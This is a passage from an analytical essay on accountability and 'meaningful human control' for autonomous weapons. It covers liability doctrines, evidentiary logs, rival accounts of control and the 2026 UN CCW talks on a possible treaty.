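However, the group also states that legal or moral liability requires that people could reasonably foresee the outcome. The two statements are compatible if "unforeseen" means something the commander should have foreseen but didn't, such as trawlers in the fishing season. They conflict if an enemy fits a trawler with a new kind of decoy that no tester could have imagined, because the commander is then liable under the group's rule but not under its premise about foreseeability.

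The group tries to support its position with vicarious liability, the doctrine under which an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The doctrine fits poorly because it normally requires an employee who did something wrong, and a vehicle cannot be negligent. It also makes the employer pay, and the employer here is the United States, not the commander.

An employer is also usually liable even if it proves that it could not have prevented the employee's mistake. The group says operators are responsible for outcomes that they are in a position to foresee and prevent, so it has added a fault requirement to the no-fault doctrine it borrowed.

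A closer comparison is the keeper of a tiger, who in many legal systems must pay if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however good the cage was. That rule would be sensible for a state that sends out armed vehicles, but it would be harsh to imprison an officer on the same basis. Navies have an intermediate measure. They can relieve a captain of command after a collision without convicting her of anything. If "liable" means that a commander may lose her command over an accident she did not foresee, the group's rule is severe but resembles this naval practice.

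The commander could also agree beforehand, as a condition of her rank, to answer for whatever the vehicle does. That would partly answer Sparrow's worry about fairness, provided she could refuse a vehicle she did not trust, since her agreement would mean little if she had to use whatever the navy sent her. The group also says that a manufacturer or programmer is presumably "design responsible" if her trust in the vehicle's abilities turns out to be misplaced, so it does not place all the responsibility on her.

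### What the plan and the log can prove

Readable plans and good logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. An investigator could use them, along with the test reports, to work out where the mistake entered:

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The approved plan | What the commander ordered, and whether she set any limits to protect fishing boats |
| Validation results | Whether anyone checked the plan, and which version they checked |
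| Test reports, with proof of who received them | What the officers knew, or could have known, about trawlers |
| The vehicle's log | Which goals it attempted, what it classified as a missile craft, and whether it departed from the plan |
| Raw sonar recordings | Whether the sonar missed something or the software misread it |

If the plan barred the vehicle from the fishing grounds and the log shows it was in the middle of them, the investigator should look at navigation. If the vehicle followed the plan exactly, the fault probably lies in the classification or in the plan itself. A plan that can be checked against the log is an improvement over orders that exist only in computer code no officer has read.

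These records do not show the commander's intent. The log will contain the same entry, "missile craft, attack, success", whether she was deceived or secretly wanted the fishermen dead. A prosecutor would have to infer her intent from other evidence, such as her messages, her earlier orders or a protective limit she deleted the night before.

Good records can also clear people. The lieutenant can produce the approved plan, the commander the validation results, and the engineer the test scores. If all of these are in order, the investigator has documented the responsibility gap without closing it.

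The log may also be at the bottom of the sea. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the vehicle would have to surface to transmit its data, which could reveal its position. It could instead release a small recording buoy before each attack, timed to surface later, but the navy under investigation would probably collect the buoy and could classify its contents. In a claim for compensation, a court could reasonably presume against a state that fails to produce the log, but it could not do so against an officer on trial, because it must presume the officer innocent.

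### Blame for the nearest person

Investigators with incomplete records may blame whoever was closest to the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes Elish's idea, the person nearest the system absorbs the blame for failures that a much wider arrangement of people and technology produced.

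The lieutenant is easy to blame because his name is on the launch order, with the time to the second. The engineer left trawlers out of the training data three years earlier, at another company, and perhaps nobody wrote it down. Better mission logs could make this imbalance worse, because they add detail about the last few hours but not the preceding years. The Naval Postgraduate School's rule also places responsibility on whoever deployed the vehicle. The US Army board that wanted to reprimand a Patriot director for not aborting a missile shows how readily investigators focus on the last person involved.

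An investigator can guard against this by asking what the lieutenant knew, how long he had and what he could have stopped. An abort button is not evidence of control if the vehicle was out of contact. Even if it was in contact, he might have been trusting a system his instructors had told him to trust. The navy already has to keep its records of who accepted each risk. It should also record who chose the training data, and keep that record for just as long.

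### Compensation without fault

The families should not have to wait for all this. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians on board, without admitting legal liability. A government can pay voluntarily, but it can also delay or refuse.

Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. For autonomous weapons, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which Malik and colleagues describe as making the state responsible instead of an individual. In a strict version, the families would only have to prove that an American vehicle sank a civilian boat. They would not need to prove intent or obtain a secret log.

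Such a rule would also give the navy a reason to improve the vehicle. Suppose it had to pay $5 million for each civilian death, and one mission in 1,000 killed six fishermen. The expected cost would be $30,000 a mission. Better sonar that halved the error rate would save $15,000 a mission, so an official could justify buying it on cost alone.

A rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense, and a government that has paid may regard the matter as closed. Payment should therefore not end the investigation or the duty to explain. The families could receive the money within months, and a named officer could later present the findings and answer questions.

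## What "meaningful human control" means, and whether states can agree on it

Campaigners argue from cases like the sunken trawler that if nobody can fairly answer for a killing that nobody controlled, the law should require control beforehand. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the coalition read to UN experts in March, treats meaningful human control as a condition of any real responsibility. In September, 128 countries agreed that autonomous weapons need "control and human judgment" to comply with the law of armed conflict, but they did not settle whether an officer controls a drone that she can no longer call back.

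### A campaign phrase and an official one

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the phrase was central to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out control in name only, such as an operator who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts her, without knowing what she is shooting at.

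The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", dates from 2012. American officials prefer "judgment" partly because armies routinely give up control of ordinary weapons. An officer cannot steer a homing missile after launch, but she used her judgment when she chose a tank as its target. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States used the campaigners' own example to defend its wording. It argued that an operator who approves every strike by reflex may have full control of the weapon while exercising hardly any judgment.

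Campaigners worry more about an officer who judges well but cannot act if she later changes her mind. She may correctly decide at noon that a valley is empty, but refugees may enter it at one. Article 36 (2016) also feared that armies would stretch the word "attack". The law requires commanders to weigh civilian harm for each attack, so a commander who treats a week of strikes across a province as a single attack would have to weigh it only once.

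Liu and Xu report that the United States criticises "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, as subjective and ambiguous. The phrase is both, but so is "appropriate", which the US government itself calls flexible. Neither term forbids anything until someone explains what it requires.

### Four accounts and one drone

The drone in the earlier example searches 400 square kilometres of desert for up to two hours and attacks the first missile launcher of a given model it finds. Suppose it has no radio link after launch, and its software recognises launchers well but cannot detect people or tents beside them.

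In its 2016 paper, Article 36 proposed four elements of control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. Humans must judge and act in time, and must be able to intervene in time. Finally, there must be accountability "to a certain standard". The drone does not meet the requirement for timely intervention. On a strict reading, many ordinary missiles would not meet it either, though much less can change during a missile's 40-second flight than during a two-hour search.

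Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set a lower bar in a primer they published in 2015. Scharre had led the group that drafted the American directive, and the two men did not want a standard that most existing weapons would fail. They require three things:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
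- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that control is effective.

None of this requires a radio link, so the drone can pass. Whether it does depends on how long the officer's information stays accurate. A square search area would be 20 kilometres on each side, and a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could cross it in half an hour. Even with fresh pictures of an empty desert, she would therefore know little about who will be there in the second hour. She could cut the search to 20 minutes, or use the drone only over a closed military range. But Horowitz and Scharre leave open how much information is enough, and two careful officers could reach opposite conclusions about the same launch.

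The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more demanding account in 2018. They began with a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to systems made up of people and machines, and derived two conditions:

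- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** For any outcome, investigators must be able to find at least one person, in design or use, who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Suppose a family has pitched a tent beside the launcher. The officer would see that as a reason to hold fire, or at least to think again. The drone will dive whether or not the tent is there, so it fails the tracking condition. It may still meet the tracing condition, because the officer knows about this blind spot and knows that people will blame her.

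A radio link would not settle the question. The drone might pass the test without one if it could recognise the tent and break off. If a supervisor had a link but saw only the label "launcher", neither she nor the drone would take the family into account.

This account explains better than the others why a person at a console may not be enough, but engineers would struggle to test whether a system satisfies it. People disagree about which reasons are relevant, and about whose reasons count when a commander and her lawyer differ. Liu and Xu call meaningful human control more a philosophy than a specific theory that people can put into practice.

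The International Committee of the Red Cross avoids some of these difficulties by proposing rules about targets. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. It would let other autonomous weapons target only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. It also supports a ban on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

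Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature reduces the risk that a target's status will change before the weapon strikes. A civilian bus may become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, then lose that status when it goes back to carrying civilians, but a missile launcher is very unlikely to stop being a lawful target. The ban on targeting people rests on a similar concern, since a soldier can surrender or be wounded in a moment, and the Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which a machine would reliably detect this. Stop Killer Robots adds that engineers can reduce bias in recognition software but not eliminate it, and that a ban would prevent biased software from choosing whom to kill.

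Our drone hunts a permitted kind of target. But since 2021 the Red Cross has also recommended that states use such weapons only where there are no civilians, and only with supervision that leaves time to intervene. Without a communications link, nobody can supervise the drone or intervene, so it doesn't meet the recommendation on supervision.

The verdicts change if the drone has a link, and change again if it hunts people:

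| Account | Launchers, no link | Launchers, with live video and an abort button | Armed men, with the same link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Fails, because nobody can intervene | Passes if the operator has good information and enough time | Fails unless the software is reliable and she can check each target |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if the officer knows enough about who will be there | Passes more easily | Passes if she can tell fighters from other armed men |
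| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails on tracking | Passes if she would notice the family and stop the drone | Fails if she and the drone could both miss a surrender |
| ICRC | Right kind of target, but too little supervision | Passes if there are no civilians in the area | Banned |

Only Horowitz and Scharre might let the officer launch the drone without a link. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, offers a legal argument for being stricter. He divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law and picking out the individual target. Before launch, the officer can establish that this model of launcher is a military objective, but she cannot pick out a particular launcher because nobody has found one yet. Sari concludes that the officer cannot discharge the whole duty when she activates the weapon. Part of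 the army's compliance with the law therefore depends on how well the drone does the rest, though this does not by itself make the launch unlawful.

The Red Cross's rules are the easiest to apply and the bluntest. They would forbid a sentry gun that fires at people, even in a fenced strip where no civilian can go, and a drone that attacks ammunition lorries, which are military only because of how an army uses them. They would also allow a drone to destroy a launcher with three soldiers inside, but forbid it to attack the same soldiers once they got out. This distinction makes sense as a way to limit mistakes, odd as it looks, because software can recognise a launcher far more reliably than a soldier who is still fighting.

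### Certifying the weapon, or commanding it

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2019 that the demand for meaningful human control puts people at the wrong stage of an attack. People identify targets badly under pressure, so having a person make the final decision may make the attack worse. She proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. People would still decide which targets were legitimate, but the weapon would have to perform better in rigorous tests than people do in similar circumstances. The launcher drone could meet this standard without a link.

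The evidence from Patriot supports her doubts about last-minute supervision. But a weapon can make fewer mistakes per attack than people and still kill more civilians. Suppose aircrews hit the wrong target in 4 percent of strikes and a drone does so in 2 percent. The drone is cheaper and puts no pilot at risk, so an army that used to order 100 strikes might now order 1,000. Mistakes would rise from four to 20.

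Certifiers also cannot foresee every use. If they test the drone in a desert and an army takes it to farmland, the software might misclassify a combine harvester with its unloading pipe raised as a launcher. They could restrict the certificate to deserts, but someone would then have to judge whether today's search area is enough like the test range, using current information about who and what is there. This is much the same judgment Horowitz and Scharre require. The officer therefore still has to make the decision, although a certificate gives her better grounds for it.

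Hepworth and colleagues propose that officers direct robots much as they direct trusted subordinates. The Prussian army developed this way of directing subordinates about 150 years ago. Hepworth and colleagues call their proposal "meaningful human command", a name taken from military vocabulary. In Australian doctrine, command covers responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, whereas control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do.

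Their proposal would change little for the launcher drone, whose officer already gives it a task and limits. It matters more for a machine that could interpret the officer's purpose. Suppose she wants to stop missile attacks on a city, and the drone finds no launchers but finds a lorry that may be carrying missiles. A lieutenant using initiative might attack the lorry, and Australian doctrine treats disciplined initiative as a duty. When a weapon does so, it attacks something its commander never had in mind, and an investigator may be unable to tell whether it was interpreting her purpose or malfunctioning. Armies also give lieutenants this freedom partly because they can punish lieutenants who abuse it.

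Hepworth and colleagues object that "control" implies micromanagement. Some campaigners may use the word that way, but Horowitz and Scharre do not, nor do Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. A commander who states her purpose, knows the weapon's limits and can answer for the result would largely satisfy both accounts.

### Killing by machine as a wrong in itself

Some critics would forbid a drone to attack people even if it never misidentified a fighter and always spared civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that one function of human control is to ensure that a moral agent, not an artificial one, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, argued in 2013 that a human should decide whether to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each death.

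On this view, a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, so when it kills a man because he matches a pattern, it offends his dignity, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot him. Better tests would not answer this objection, and neither would more control, if control means setting limits in advance and letting the machine pick which man dies.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that war is already impersonal. Artillery crews shell trenches without seeing the men in them. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that an autonomous weapon does no more damage to a victim's dignity than a bomb from a manned aircraft. If such a weapon would also kill fewer civilians, an army that refused to use it would let some people die to respect a principle about how others are killed.

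This is a good answer to the claim that death by machine is uniquely degrading for the victim, but a weaker one to the complaint about how the decision to kill is made. An officer chose to shell that trench, and people can ask her why. If a drone picks one man out of a crowd because he fits a profile, nobody has decided anything about him or the group he was in. Reasonable people disagree about whether that makes his death worse or only harder to explain, and no experiment will settle the question.

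It is also unclear which weapons the objection covers. It hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles, and its defenders need to say whether it applies to the launcher, which has a crew inside.

PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, makes a more modest claim. It accepts that well-designed autonomous weapons could distinguish military targets from civilian ones, but holds that proportionality judgments depend on values and the particular situation, so a minimum of human control is indispensable. A government can agree with this without thinking that killing by machine is wrong in itself, but it must still decide whether a human judgment made before launch is enough.

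### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would become a treaty. The group met for 30 days over the next three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch.

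The GGE's draft grew weaker on several points. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 version that prohibited using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* complained that the draft no longer made clear that a lack of control warranted a prohibition. The organisation added that it cared more about the substance than the exact term.

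The requirement that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable was missing in January but returned in the July draft. By 3 September it no longer included "explainable", and the other three terms were removed before the group adopted its report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and that the final version also leaves out design, development and ethical considerations. According to the chair, the adopted text still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

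The longest argument was about control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegations in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can exercise control indirectly, for instance beforehand. At the last session he offered a compromise that allowed both, and he changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment".

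Delegates thought the change in word order mattered, as the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows. Israel welcomed it because the old order could suggest that someone must control the weapon throughout its operation. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it might include a machine controlling itself. Britain supported the new order, arguing that armed forces also exercise control through rules and governance, and that the human judgment those measures put into effect matters most.

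Suppose that an hour after launching the drone, the officer learns that refugees are crossing the search area. Israel proposed wording under which people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the weapon's use complied with the law. Under that wording, the officer would not need any particular means of stopping the drone. Norway proposed that people "must retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgments, including when circumstances change. Without a communications link or some built-in way of detecting the refugees, the drone would probably not meet Norway's requirement.

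Norway denied that this meant constant direct control. Its delegate explained that if the law requires a judgment at a certain moment, somebody must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. Singapore, responding to similar wording from Ireland, pointed to air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene. This objection is fair for a ship's gun but weak for a drone that searches for two hours. A rule could reasonably require more human control over weapons that leave people more time to intervene.

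Pakistan identified another weakness in the compromise. If an officer need only determine in good faith beforehand that the attack will be lawful, she can satisfy the rule no matter what the weapon then does. Its delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. The ICRC's delegate took a middle position, saying that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

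Delegations also disagreed about the practical measures, such as limits on target types, duration and area. The Red Cross considered them a minimum that every user must meet. Israel called them examples that states might use where appropriate. Norway and Nigeria wanted the draft to mention a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make. In Norway's view, somebody would have to authorise the weapon again after it reached that limit. For the launcher drone that number is one, but without such a limit a reusable aircraft with eight missiles might make eight attacks based on one decision.

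The group adopted its report without a vote in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date is the 4th because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The text keeps the new word order and accepts indirect control. Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. States that read the references this way can support them without changing any of their weapons.

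They made more progress on the definition. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had. That is stricter than the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which depends partly on intended use. He reads "specific group of targets" the way the Pentagon reads its own similar phrase, to include a particular formation but not a model of launcher, so the drone falls within the definition.

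### Negotiate or elaborate

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The resolution put pressure on the five opponents, but the convention works by consensus, so any of them that belongs to it could still block a negotiating mandate.

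Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had already circulated a draft mandate for the convention's review conference in November. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027, another 15 in 2028, and a draft protocol, which would be a binding treaty attached to the convention. Seven countries wanted to finish in 2027.

The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November and agreed that its 128 parties will "launch the elaboration" of an international instrument over two years. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Jurist reports that experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states have put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The experts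 may well argue over the same sentences under either verb, but no government has committed itself to a treaty.

The United States favours voluntary norms. A week after the September agreement, its delegate praised the new language on control and asked for several more years of expert work, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Americans want to spell out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. They also want states to share, voluntarily, how they follow the law in practice. Such exchanges could be useful, particularly for countries without a review procedure, but a government could describe an excellent procedure and later waive it.

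Russia told the same meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control an important element of compliance with the law but said that states should decide its form and methods for themselves, which would make a requirement for human control hard to breach.

China's position is harder to place. It supports developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. During the September talks it said that the draft did not address some of its concerns, but it did not name them in that statement. It backed a ban in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues note that its criteria were technologically and logically implausible. China then counted a weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started, so a ban on those terms would have allowed nearly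 every weapon that an army would want to buy.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama lead the states that want a binding protocol. Austria told the September meeting that another mandate only for discussion would solve nothing, and Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days a year if states could agree only on such a mandate. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. France could accept a negotiating mandate but was willing to look for an alternative that would win consensus. India wanted more time for deliberation, and Türkiye has said that the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty.

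States that want a treaty could eventually write one outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would then not need American or Russian consent to adopt the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people. South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the talks, and a treaty without the leading military powers would not cover many of the most advanced weapons. Its members would at least have to apply its rules to their own forces and to any drones they bought from abroad.

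If everyone stays in the talks, the experts will have to return to the case of the officer and the refugees. Even if the new instrument makes the September wording binding law, Israel could read it as permitting the drone without a link and Norway could read it as forbidding it. Stating when an officer must be able to stop a weapon, and how long she may be unable to do so, would do more to settle the dispute than adding another adjective before "control".
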